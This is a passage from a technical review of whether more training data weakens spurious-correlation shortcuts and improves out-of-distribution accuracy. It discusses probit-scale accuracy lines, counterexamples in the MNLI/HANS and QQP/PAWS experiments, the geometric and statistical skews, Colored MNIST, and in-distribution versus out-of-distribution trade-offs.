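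### Why a shortcut can produce the same line

It is tempting to read these rising lines as a refutation of the spurious-correlation account. But the Gaussian model of core and spurious features, in which the learner relies on a shortcut at every sample size, predicts a line of just this kind. In that model, ID accuracy is about Φ((a + b)/S) and, if the shift multiplies the spurious mean by *k*, OOD accuracy is about Φ((a + kb)/S). Here *a* and *b* are the core and spurious evidence, and only *S* depends on the number of training examples. Moving to the probit scale removes Φ from both formulas, and dividing the second by the first removes *S*, which leaves

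probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ [ (a + kb) / (a + b) ] × probit(ID accuracy)

Changing the number of training examples moves the learner along a straight line without changing the line's slope, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

The slope depends on the relative strength of the core and spurious evidence and on what the shift does to the shortcut. With a = 3 and b = 1, the slope is 0.75 if the shortcut stops working and 0.5 if it reverses. With a = 1 and b = 3, the slopes are 0.25 and −0.5. So the line should rise whenever the core features dominate, and also when a dominant shortcut stops working without reversing. A rising line therefore rules out only a shortcut that reverses strongly enough to outweigh the core features.

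Miller and colleagues offer their own Gaussian theory, which also explains one of the exceptions. In their model, the line can break down when a shift changes how the features vary together, as adding random pixel noise to CIFAR-10 does.

If the shortcut weakens at all, k and the slope are both below 1.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy at slope 0.75 | OOD accuracy at slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 74% |
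| 95% | 89% | 79% |
| 99% | 96% | 88% |

At a slope of 0.5, cutting the ID error rate from 10% to 1% only about halves the OOD error rate, from 26% to 12%. If that cut in ID errors takes a hundred times as much data, so does halving the OOD errors. The model keeps improving under shift, but the ratio of its OOD error rate to its ID error rate rises from 2.6 to 12.

Accuracy also stops rising with more data at some point. When the shortcut vanishes or reverses under the shift, even unlimited data leaves the model less accurate than a classifier that uses only the core features. Well before accuracy reaches this limit, the learning curve looks the same as it would without one.

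The SQuAD slopes, which are slightly above one, do not necessarily conflict with this because they are in raw F1 points. In the middle column of the table above, ID accuracy rises by 4 points between the last two rows and OOD accuracy by nearly 7, so the slope in raw points is about 1.7 even though the probit slope is 0.75. The gap between ID and OOD accuracy can therefore narrow in percentage points while the ratio of the two error rates grows.

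Some theory does guarantee that more data helps, but only for small shifts. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, bound the difference between a model's training loss and its worst loss on any distribution close to the training one. The simpler of their two bounds has the form

difference ≤ ε + C/√n

where ε measures how much small changes to the inputs can raise the loss, and C depends on the number of features and the size of the shift. More examples shrink only the second term. To reduce ε, they trained models on deliberately perturbed inputs, and with this method accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose with the number of training examples. They note that the bound becomes useless for large shifts, such as the one from photographs to cartoons.

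### Language models

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for a similar regularity in language models, using loss instead of accuracy. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each one they compared the loss on general web text with the loss on tests of commonsense and factual knowledge, where they counted only the loss on the correct answer. They fitted a formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proposed in 2024 for a single architecture:

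L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses a model trained on a given collection of text could reach on each dataset, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. The formula fitted well across architectures and training settings. Checkpoints trained on more text lay further along the curve, with lower loss on both datasets.

The choice of pretraining text moved the curve itself. Switching between three large text collections shifted it substantially, and removing duplicates from one of them shifted it slightly. It changed little when the model's size or optimiser changed, or when Llama, a transformer, was replaced with Mamba, which has a quite different architecture.

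The results match the weak prediction of the spurious-correlation account fairly well. More text of the same kind lowers the test loss toward a floor, E_test, and reaching a different floor requires different text. However, nobody identified a shortcut in these experiments, so the floor could equally reflect knowledge that the text doesn't contain. Later checkpoints had also received more parameter updates, so the curves don't isolate the effect of new examples. Lower loss also doesn't always mean more correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, one Mamba model's loss followed the formula closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

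### Heart recordings

Medicine offers a more direct comparison of ID and OOD learning curves. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, trained more than 120 models on subsets of CODE, a collection of 2.3 million electrocardiograms with labels for six abnormalities of rhythm and conduction. They described the effect of the number of recordings D with the formula

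loss = E + B · D^(−β)

where E is again a floor. Ten times as many recordings multiply the excess loss, the part above the floor, by 10^(−β), so a larger exponent means that data helps more.

For models trained on the labels, the ID exponent was 0.129 with a transformer and 0.39 with a ResNet, a convolutional network. Ten times the data would remove about 26% of the transformer's excess loss and 59% of the ResNet's. The OOD exponents were all positive, but most were far smaller. The transformer's exponent was 0.013 on a separate collection of rhythm diagnoses and 0.004 on detecting structural heart disease, so ten times the data would remove only about 3% and 1% of the excess loss.

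The ResNet's measured losses show how much the result depends on the test. Each figure is the lowest loss for a range of training-set sizes.

| Test | 1,000–10,000 recordings | 10,000–100,000 | 100,000–1 million | Over 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rhythm and conduction classes (CPSC2018) | 0.236 | 0.178 | 0.138 | 0.128 |
| Structural heart disease (EchoNext) | 0.226 | 0.232 | 0.226 | 0.225 |
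| Patient's sex (MIMIC-IV) | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.593 | 0.588 |

More data almost halved the loss on the first test, which is close to the training task, but made almost no difference on structural heart disease.

Li and colleagues also fitted a power law in which the excess OOD loss is proportional to the excess ID loss raised to an exponent κ. If κ is 1, halving the excess ID loss also halves the excess OOD loss. For models trained on labels, κ averaged about 0.13, so halving the excess ID loss would cut the excess OOD loss by only about 9%. Of the 44 combinations of model type and test, 43 had a κ below 1.

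The small exponents are hard to interpret because the data had no planted shortcut and the shift combined new patients and hospitals with new diagnostic tasks. A model can learn to recognise six rhythm problems without learning the signs of structural disease, so it may detect that disease poorly even if it doesn't rely on spurious features. Consistent with this explanation, self-supervised training, in which the model learns from the recordings without labels, raised the average OOD data exponent 16-fold for transformers and 4-fold for ResNets.

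The evaluation may also overstate the benefit of extra data. Li and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on labelled examples from each target dataset, so the model could correct a misleading association before the test. They also reported the best result across training steps, which would hide any decline in OOD performance after an early peak.

### Time series

In forecasting, the choice of error measure can change the comparison. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, trained transformers on subsets of a corpus with about 17 billion time points from 39 datasets, covering areas such as transport, climate and energy. The subsets of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion points kept a similar mix of sources, so using a larger subset is close to adding more data from one distribution. The OOD tests used datasets absent from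 training.

Error fell roughly as a power law as training data increased, both in and out of distribution. According to the fitted curves, doubling the data reduces the average percentage error to about 90% of its previous value out of distribution and about 97% in distribution, so the models appear to gain more under shift. But when Yao and colleagues measured negative log-likelihood, which scores the whole predicted range of outcomes instead of a single forecast, in-distribution results improved faster. More data helped in both settings on both measures, but which setting benefited more depends on the measure.

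This study also had no planted shortcut. The scaling pattern differed on a second group of unseen datasets, which Yao and colleagues attribute to how closely each dataset resembles the training corpus. Architecture also mattered more here than in the language-model experiments. Two specialised designs, Moirai and Chronos, forecast better than plain transformers on ID data but worse on OOD data as the models grew.

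### Longer chains of reasoning

Some of the clearest recent gains come from an artificial task with a known correct rule. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) studied whether language models can solve problems with more steps than any in their training data. Each problem gives a sequence of Greek letters and a list of operations to apply in order, such as reversing the sequence or moving its first letter to the end. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on up to 1,666 three-step problems with every intermediate result written out (chain of thought). They tested it on 500 new problems of each length.

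| Share of training problems used | Three steps (ID) | Five steps | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.9% | 78.0% | 58.7% |
| 20% | 95.3% | 84.3% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 98.1% | 91.4% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% |

Accuracy on seven-step problems rose by 30 points, although the model never trained on a problem longer than three steps. On the probit scale, the four pairs of three-step and seven-step accuracies fall close to a line with a slope of about 0.96, much as the accuracies of the 2021 image classifiers did.

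Part of the improvement arises because a small chance of error at each step compounds over a longer chain. If errors were equally likely at every step, the three-step scores would imply a seven-step accuracy of 82% with a tenth of the data and 98% with all of it. The model's actual accuracy was about 23 points lower than this with a tenth of the data and 10 points lower with all of it. Long chains therefore caused errors beyond compounding, perhaps because one of the operations doubles every letter and can produce sequences longer than any in training. Training on more three-step problems also reduced this extra loss by over half.

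Liang and colleagues trained for three passes over the data at every sample size, so ten times as many problems also meant ten times as many parameter updates. Some of the gain may therefore come from the longer training. The task is also unusually favourable to more data, because it has no planted shortcut and each written step records the current sequence and the remaining operations. A model that has learned to carry out a single step correctly therefore needs to learn nothing else to solve a chain of any length.

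Models trained to give only the final answer did much worse. After training on all the three-step problems, they scored 76% on three steps and 11% on seven. If the only cause were errors compounding over more steps, they would have scored about 50% on seven. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to spurious correlations, which is plausible, but they did not identify the correlations or report how these models' scores changed with the amount of data. Doing seven operations without writing anything down is also harder than doing three, so the low score alone does not show that the models learned a shortcut.

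## How can more of the same data weaken a shortcut?

Most real shortcuts sometimes fail, and a larger sample contains more of the cases where they do. In 727 of MNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis does not follow. A random tenth of MNLI would contain about 73 such counterexamples. Their share is the same in both, so word overlap predicts entailment equally well. But if a model needs a few hundred counterexamples to learn how they differ from ordinary pairs, it can learn this only from the full dataset.

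The main reply to the spurious-correlation account is that a model may rely on a shortcut only because it has seen too few examples to learn anything better. The account is right that more data leaves the correlation as strong as before, but when the core features are enough to predict the label, the most accurate rule for the training distribution does not need the shortcut.

The count of 727 comes from Tu and colleagues, whose 2020 experiments are the main evidence for the reply. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261 in the same dataset, so the teams evidently used different criteria.

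### Scores on HANS and PAWS

Besides NLI, Tu and colleagues studied paraphrase identification, in which a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Their training set was QQP, about 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora. When two questions in QQP contain exactly the same words, they are usually paraphrases. Tu and colleagues found only 247 exceptions, about one in every 1,470 pairs in the training set. The challenge set PAWS targets the shortcut of treating shared words as shared meaning, using pairs that have the same words but differ in meaning. In one pair, the first question asks whether all dogs are smart or some can be dumb, and the second swaps "smart" and "dumb".

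| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, no pretraining | 78.1% | 49.1% | 85.3% | 38.9% |
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

The overlap shortcut gives the right answer on half of the HANS pairs, so a model that always followed it would score 50%. The two models without pretraining score almost exactly 50%, while every pretrained model scores higher. On PAWS, no model reaches 50%, and BERT-base scores 4.5 points lower with pretraining than without it.

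Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models do well on HANS because pretraining lets them learn more from the few counterexamples in their fine-tuning data, not because they have already met HANS's sentence patterns in general text. BERT-base's scores fit this explanation. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are of the type that McCoy and colleagues labelled lexical overlap, where the hypothesis can reuse the premise's words in any order. BERT-base scored 76% on that part of HANS, but only 53% where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains the words "the manager saw the tourists", but doesn't imply them. However, this second kind of pair may also just be harder.

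### Removing the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues tested their explanation by deleting counterexamples. They removed increasing numbers of MNLI's non-entailment pairs, starting with those with the highest word overlap, and trained the models on the rest. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model. After they had deleted 6.4%, most pretrained models scored near 50%, no better than models without pretraining. Deleting the same number of pairs at random left HANS accuracy roughly unchanged.

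The deleted 6.4% of the whole training set is about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727. Most of the deleted pairs therefore had high but incomplete overlap, so the drop to chance does not isolate the effect of the 727.

Tu and colleagues come closer to isolating such pairs in a test on QQP. They used a BERT-base model whose PAWS score had risen from 36.1% to 45.9% with training on several related datasets at once. They then deleted 228 counterexamples from QQP (they give both 247 and 228 as the total).

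| Pairs deleted from QQP | QQP accuracy | PAWS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 45.9% |
| 228 at random | 91.3% | 44.3% |
| 228 counterexamples | 91.3% | 38.2% |

These 228 pairs make up 0.06% of QQP. Removing them lowered PAWS accuracy by about 6 points more than removing 228 random pairs did, and eliminated most of the gain from the extra datasets. Accuracy on QQP itself did not change, so testing only on QQP would have missed the effect.

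Both experiments are good evidence that counterexamples matter, but much weaker evidence that a larger dataset would help. Deleting 6.4% of MNLI at random removes only about 47 of the 727 counterexamples, so HANS accuracy should barely move even if the number of counterexamples is very important. Deleting counterexamples on purpose lowers their share as well as their number, and the lower share makes the shortcut more reliable. Collecting more data of the same kind changes only the number. A direct test would be to train models on random halves, tenths and hundredths of MNLI, and to compare the random tenth with a full-sized dataset that keeps only 73 counterexamples. That comparison would separate the effect of their number from that of their share.

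### How many counterexamples does a model need?

The number of examples a model needs depends heavily on the pattern. To see why pretraining had helped so much more on HANS than on PAWS, Tu and colleagues trained models directly on up to 11,990 examples from each. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly, and the models had difficulty reaching about 90% even with all the examples. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9 words, while PAWS sentences average 21 words and have more complex grammar. Accuracy on PAWS also fell as sentences got longer.

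Suppose a model needs 12,000 PAWS-like pairs to reach 90%. QQP would have to grow about 49-fold, to almost 18 million pairs, to contain that many counterexamples. This crude estimate ignores that some PAWS pairs are true paraphrases, which makes it too high, and that a model trained on PAWS alone has no competing shortcut to overcome, which makes it too low. Still, it suggests why a few hundred counterexamples could be enough for much of HANS but far too few for PAWS.

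Counterexamples also take longer to learn. HANS accuracy kept rising for several epochs after ID accuracy had levelled off, so Tu and colleagues separately tracked the non-entailment pairs with at least 80% word overlap. Training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all of MNLI. With this longer training, BERT-base scored 62.5% on HANS, up from 53.8% in McCoy and colleagues' run. On PAWS, the gain over earlier work was only 2.6 points. Stopping training once ID accuracy levels off may therefore be too early.

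### Why rare examples can have a large effect

A few hundred pairs can matter among hundreds of thousands because neural networks usually train on a loss that gives more weight to examples they get wrong. In the Gaussian model of the spurious-correlation account, so few pairs could not matter, because its learner gives every example equal weight.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, work out the consequences for a network that has learned a shortcut and nothing else. Let λ be the share of training examples on which the shortcut is right. The network's best strategy is to give the shortcut's answer a probability of λ. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, each example then pushes the network towards the core feature in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer. That probability is 1 − λ on an ordinary example and λ on a counterexample. Multiplying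 by the share of each kind gives

push from ordinary examples = λ × (1 − λ)

push from counterexamples = (1 − λ) × λ

If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the 1% of examples that contradict it provide half of the push towards the core feature, as much as the other 99% combined.

The total push is still weak. Without a shortcut, the untrained network would give each answer a probability of ½, so the push would be ½. The shortcut reduces this to a fraction 4λ(1 − λ) of its size, which is 36% when λ is 0.9 and about 4% when λ is 0.99. A strong shortcut therefore slows the learning of the core feature but doesn't stop it.

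Qiu and colleagues confirmed this in experiments on strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature was the product of certain entries, which determined the label exactly, and the shortcut was a simpler function of other entries. The network received fresh examples at every step to simulate unlimited data. It eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. On datasets of limited size, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse overall performance. The unlimited-data result is the clearest reply to the account, but the conditions were ideal, since the core feature had no noise and training could go on as long as necessary.

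The core feature came to determine the network's answer, but some neurons kept responding to the shortcut after others had learned the core feature. When the correlation was strong, the weights of these shortcut neurons stayed large.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives from a simplified model that improvement on ordinary examples always slows down, while improvement on a counterexample can speed up if the shortcut influences it strongly enough. This is at least consistent with the late gains on MNLI's counterexamples.

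### Why shortcuts persist when core features suffice

A model can keep using a shortcut even when the core feature alone predicts every label correctly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) give two reasons for this in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew. A larger sample affects the two skews differently.

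**Geometric skew** concerns the size of the weights a classifier needs. Nagarajan and colleagues consider a max-margin classifier, the linear classifier with the smallest weights that classifies every training example correctly by at least a fixed margin. They found that on handwritten digits and small photographs, fitting more examples takes larger weights. Fitting the counterexamples alone therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset. To keep its weights small, the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut for the ordinary examples and small core weights for the counterexamples.

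Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the counterexamples divided by the size needed for the whole dataset. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w_s satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

The shortcut's weight must be close to 0 when r is close to 1. When r is close to 0, the weight is nearly 1 or larger, and reversing the shortcut at test time flips many of the classifier's answers.

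Whether more data helps depends on how r changes. If the necessary weights grow as a power of the number of examples, n^α, and counterexamples make up a fixed share q, then r equals q^α. This does not depend on n, so more data does not change the skew. If the weights grow more slowly, r rises towards 1. With logarithmic growth and 1% counterexamples, r would be 0.5 at 10,000 examples and 0.67 at a million, which would lower the upper limit on w_s from 1 to 0.5. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that the weights grow because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. If so, the growth might eventually slow on a task with a limited variety of hard cases, but they did not test this.

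**Statistical skew** comes from stopping training after a finite time. Early on, the network is about equally wrong on all examples, so its first updates follow the average example. If the shortcut is right with probability p, these updates give it a weight proportional to 2p − 1. Later updates can undo this, but they shrink as the loss shrinks. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, when there is no geometric skew, the shortcut's contribution relative to the core features after training time t lies, up to constants, between

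ln[(1 + p) / (1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t  and  ln[p / (1 − p)] / ln t

Neither expression contains the number of examples, so a larger sample with the same p helps only if it leads to longer training. Even then, the limits fall slowly. Training for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 lowers both by a quarter, and halving them from their values at 1,000 steps takes a million steps.

To isolate statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced dataset and then copied the ordinary examples until they outnumbered the counterexamples ten to one. The copies add no new points to fit, so they don't change the geometry. Even so, neural networks trained on the unbalanced version were more vulnerable when the shortcut changed, on both digits and photographs. The two versions contained the same counterexamples, so the counterexamples' share of the data must matter as well as their number. Collecting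 more of the same data doesn't change that share.

The skews may be mild in practice, at least on easy tasks. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) trained small neural networks on points from four well-separated circular clusters. The shortcut agreed with the label in most of the data and was independent of it in the rest. With ordinary training, the networks stayed robust until about 99% of the data followed the shortcut.

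### Experiments that vary the size of the training set

The cleanest comparison of training set sizes with a planted shortcut comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* They trained image classifiers on a version of Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour predicts its class during training but misleads at test time. For comparison, they trained another model on greyscale images, so it could not use colour.

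| Training examples | OOD accuracy, ordinary training | OOD accuracy, greyscale images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69% | 82% | 13 points |
| 2,000 | 90% | 93% | 3 points |

Quadrupling the training data raised OOD accuracy by 21 points. The greyscale model, which had no access to colour, gained 11 points, so roughly half of the improvement probably came from recognising digits better. The other 10 points narrowed the gap between the two models, as one would expect if the larger sample weakened the colour shortcut.

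In Arjovsky and colleagues' original Colored MNIST, 25% of the labels are wrong, so no model that relies on shape could score 93% on it. The labels in this version must be much cleaner, at least in the test set, so shape predicts the label better than colour does.

Some of the benefit at such small sizes may also come from removing shortcuts that exist only by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers an irrelevant feature that is equally likely to be present or absent. The probability that it takes the same value in all *n* examples of a class is 2^(1−n). Among 10,000 such features, about 20 would match across all 10 examples in a class of 10, but probably none would match across all examples in a class of 20.

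Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, varied dataset size along with two properties of the shortcut in NLI. Prevalence is the share of examples in which the shortcut appears at all, and strength is how often it is right when it does. Together with dataset size, they determine the number of counterexamples:

counterexamples = examples × prevalence × (1 − strength)

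Doubling the dataset doubles the number of counterexamples, the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Doubling the shortcut's error rate, for instance by lowering its strength from 90% to 80%, also doubles it. Dranker and colleagues found that models trained the ordinary way were less accurate on counterexamples when the shortcut was stronger.

The experiments on dataset size compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which splits the training data into groups and penalises features whose relation to the label differs between groups. With an artificial shortcut, a token added to each hypothesis, IRM's advantage seemed to shrink as the dataset grew, as would be expected if more data weakened the shortcut even under ordinary training. With natural shortcuts, by contrast, ordinary training did better than IRM on small datasets, and for word overlap IRM moved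 ahead only at the largest size. These results compare two methods, so they are only indirect evidence about how ordinary training improves with data.

In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) report what looks like a much larger benefit. They trained networks on digits of a single colour, using either 1,000 images or all of MNIST, and tested them on three other colours. In their most favourable case, a ResNet18 trained on red digits, the average drop in accuracy with the full data was about a third of the drop with 1,000 images. The table gives the average accuracy on the three unseen colours for every combination.

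| Training colour | ResNet18, 1,000 images | ResNet18, all images | Small network, 1,000 images | Small network, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16% | 73% | 57% | 73% |
| Yellow | 35% | 51% | 64% | 83% |
| Green | 16% | 70% | 78% | 44% |
| Blue | 18% | 48% | 81% | 73% |
| Average | 21% | 60% | 70% | 68% |

More data helped ResNet18 with every colour. The small two-layer network improved with two colours and got worse with the other two, and its average hardly changed.

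Every training digit in this experiment had the same colour, so colour could not predict the label and no image could serve as a counterexample. The experiment therefore doesn't test the counterexample mechanism. The ResNet18 results instead show that more data can make a model less sensitive to an irrelevant property that never varied in training.

### When more data leaves the shortcut in place

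A larger sample cannot contain counterexamples to a shortcut if the training distribution has none. Truong and Truong (*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, 2026) added coloured borders to photographs from ten classes and varied how often the colour matched the class. When the colour matched half the time, the network scored 78% on photographs without borders. When it matched 95% of the time, the network scored 58.5%, and when it always matched, the network scored 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

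More often, the training data contains counterexamples, but too few for the model to learn a difficult pattern, as with PAWS. Sreekumar and Boddeti reproduced this with points arranged like the sails of a windmill, where the correct boundary was much more complicated than the shortcut. Networks relied less on the shortcut as the researchers increased the share of data in which it was independent of the label, and larger networks relied on it less than smaller ones. They varied this share and not the total number of examples, so their results don't show how much ordinary data would have the same effect. Adding counterexamples on purpose also raises their share, but *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that doing so lowered the accuracy of vision-language models on ordinary examples.

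The case for more data is weakest when the core features are too noisy to predict the label well. Dranker and colleagues built a toy version of NLI in which, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' Colored MNIST, the core feature was right in 75% of training examples and the shortcut in 85%. About 15% of the training examples were counterexamples to the shortcut, a far larger share than in MNLI. Yet a model trained in the ordinary way scored 0% when the shortcut reversed at test time.

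They got a very different result when they added an artificial shortcut to SNLI, a real NLI dataset. The shortcut was right 80% of the time, while a BERT model trained without it scored about 90%, so this time the core features were more predictive than the shortcut. A model trained in the ordinary way still scored 79% on a test where the shortcut was always wrong.

Natural shortcuts can fall in between. In SNLI, the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. In Dranker and colleagues' training data, this shortcut applied to 82% of about 305,000 examples and predicted the right label for 80% of those, leaving roughly 50,000 counterexamples. BERT still scored only 63% on test examples where the shortcut was wrong, compared with 97% where it was right. Human annotators also agreed less about the labels of those harder examples, so some of the gap may reflect ambiguous sentences,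 which more data would not resolve.

Noise can also reverse the benefit of larger models. When Sreekumar and Boddeti made their circular clusters overlap, so that no rule based on the core feature could be perfect, larger networks relied more on the shortcut, especially when the data contained few examples that contradicted it. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) offers an explanation. A network has fewer training examples to memorise if it relies on the shortcut than if it relies on a noisy core feature, which is misleading for many of them.

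In such cases the training data may still contain the information needed to identify the core feature, but only in the differences between sources. Dranker and colleagues' toy dataset had two halves, in which the shortcut was right 80% and 90% of the time. IRM used this difference to identify the shortcut, and scored 100% on the same test where ordinary training scored 0%. Zhou and colleagues analyse how much data this approach needs in a linear model. If γ measures how much the shortcut's relation to the label varies between sources, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/γ², so halving γ requires four times as many examples. If the relation is the same in every source, no number of examples is enough.

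## When does accuracy under shift fall as data or in-distribution accuracy grows?

Researchers have documented many cases in which a change that should have improved a model lowered its accuracy under shift. These cases come from three kinds of experiment, all often cited as evidence that more data hurts. In the first, researchers compare many models trained on the same data and find that those with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower accuracy under shift. In the second, they train one kind of model on increasingly large samples of a single dataset. In the third, they add data from a new source, such as a second hospital. Only the second kind directly varies the amount of in-distribution data, and there are few such experiments.

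### More accurate models that do worse under shift

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 image classifiers and tested them on 172 pairs of an ID and an OOD dataset. They found that OOD accuracy never systematically fell as ID accuracy rose, so they advise maximising ID accuracy. On some pairs, the two accuracies rose together. On others, models with nearly identical ID accuracy differed widely under shift, every model failed under shift, or the two accuracies were unrelated.

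Some of these classifiers were trained on a full training set and others on only 10 or 100 images per class, so the lack of a downward trend is some evidence that extra data rarely does systematic harm. The evidence is weak because the classifiers also differed in architecture, data augmentation and training settings, which could hide a decline in any one kind of model.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found declines in OOD accuracy that Wenzel and colleagues had not. They worked mainly with the tumour-detection dataset Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in random seed, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten epochs. For most of the ten networks, the retrained versions with slightly higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

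The range of ID accuracies was narrow, so they widened it with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and penalises them for being alike. To the usual loss it adds

penalty = λ · Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ

where the sum runs over all training images and all pairs of copies. The gradient ∇gᵢ records which features copy i responds to, so the dot product is large when two copies rely on the same features. This gave 24,000 more models, and the downward pattern became obvious. In several of the networks OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

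Teney and colleagues then trained models with ordinary methods on five other datasets, recording in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift after every epoch. They report at least some reversal on four of the five datasets.

- On research abstracts from different periods, which the model sorts into 172 subjects, the trade-off was clear.
- It was also clear on synthetic bird photographs, though this benchmark deliberately reverses the link between bird and background at test time.
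- On internet comments, it was pronounced when they fine-tuned a whole language model and minimal when they trained only a last layer.
- On yearbook portraits, a small trade-off appeared among the most accurate models.
- On hospital readmissions, the two accuracies mostly rose together.

### How choosing models by ID accuracy hides the trade-off

Teney and colleagues reproduced one of Wenzel and colleagues' patterns from their own Camelyon17 results. They kept only the ordinary models retrained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together. The downward lines no longer appeared, and the models formed a vertical strip, with similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy.

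Selecting models by ID accuracy has the same effect. Suppose a model has ID accuracies of 90%, 94% and 96% at three checkpoints during training, and OOD accuracies of 80%, 84% and 78%. Someone who keeps only the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy keeps the last one and never sees that the second was six points better under shift. If they do this for every model, all their results come from the end of training, where ID accuracy hardly varies. Teney and colleagues criticise a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for ID accuracy, obtained 98–99% each time, and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

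This objection applies only partly to Wenzel and colleagues. They chose their training settings from a preliminary search to include the best performers, but their models trained on 10 images per class must have covered a wide range of ID accuracies. The two findings are compatible, because ID accuracy can be a good guide for choosing between quite different models but a bad one for deciding when to stop training a particular model. Neither finding is much evidence about the effect of collecting more data, because Teney and colleagues' extra epochs reused the same images.

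### A theorem about features, not sample size

Teney and colleagues also prove that a reversal can occur in linear regression. In their model, core features x_c determine the target y up to some noise, and each spurious feature x_s is a noisy copy of the target:

y = γ · x_c + noise

x_s = y + α · noise

The factor α differs between the training and test distributions. According to the theorem, letting the model use one more spurious feature lowers its in-distribution loss, and raises its out-of-distribution loss if α changes enough.

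For example, a model might have one core feature and one spurious feature, with γ set to 1 and the core feature and both noise terms normal with a variance of 1. Using only the core feature gives an average squared error of 1 under either distribution. If α is 1 in training, the best model with both features averages them, and its ID error is 0.5, half that of the core-only model. If α is 3 at test time, its error rises to (1 + 9)/4, or 2.5, which is more than double that of the core-only model.

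The theorem assumes the best possible weights for each set of features, so sample size doesn't enter. One can add it to the example by estimating the two weights from n training examples with least squares. The average OOD error is then

2.5 + 3/(n − 3)

The error under shift is about 2.9 with 10 examples and 2.5 with 100, so more data helps even though adding the spurious feature hurts. Teney and colleagues doubt that more data alone would prevent such trade-offs. The example supports their doubt, because the error never approaches the value of 1 that the core feature alone would give. But it gives no reason to expect more data to increase the error.

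### Reversals hidden inside an average

Salaudeen and colleagues used a method called OODSelect to find reversals that a test set's average can hide. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. They then used an optimiser to search for a group of these examples, of a chosen size, on which accuracy fell most consistently as ID accuracy rose. They selected the examples using some of the models and measured the correlation on others, so that a chance pattern in one set of models would not count.

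The table gives the largest group they found in each test set with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| OOD test set | Examples | Largest group with a reversal | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Internet comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from another collection) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
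| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (animals at a new camera) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

These groups are not just the hardest examples. When Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was weak. Random groups kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. The groups also had some recognisable content. Among the animal photographs, the method tended to select partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, and to leave out bobcats centred in daylight pictures.

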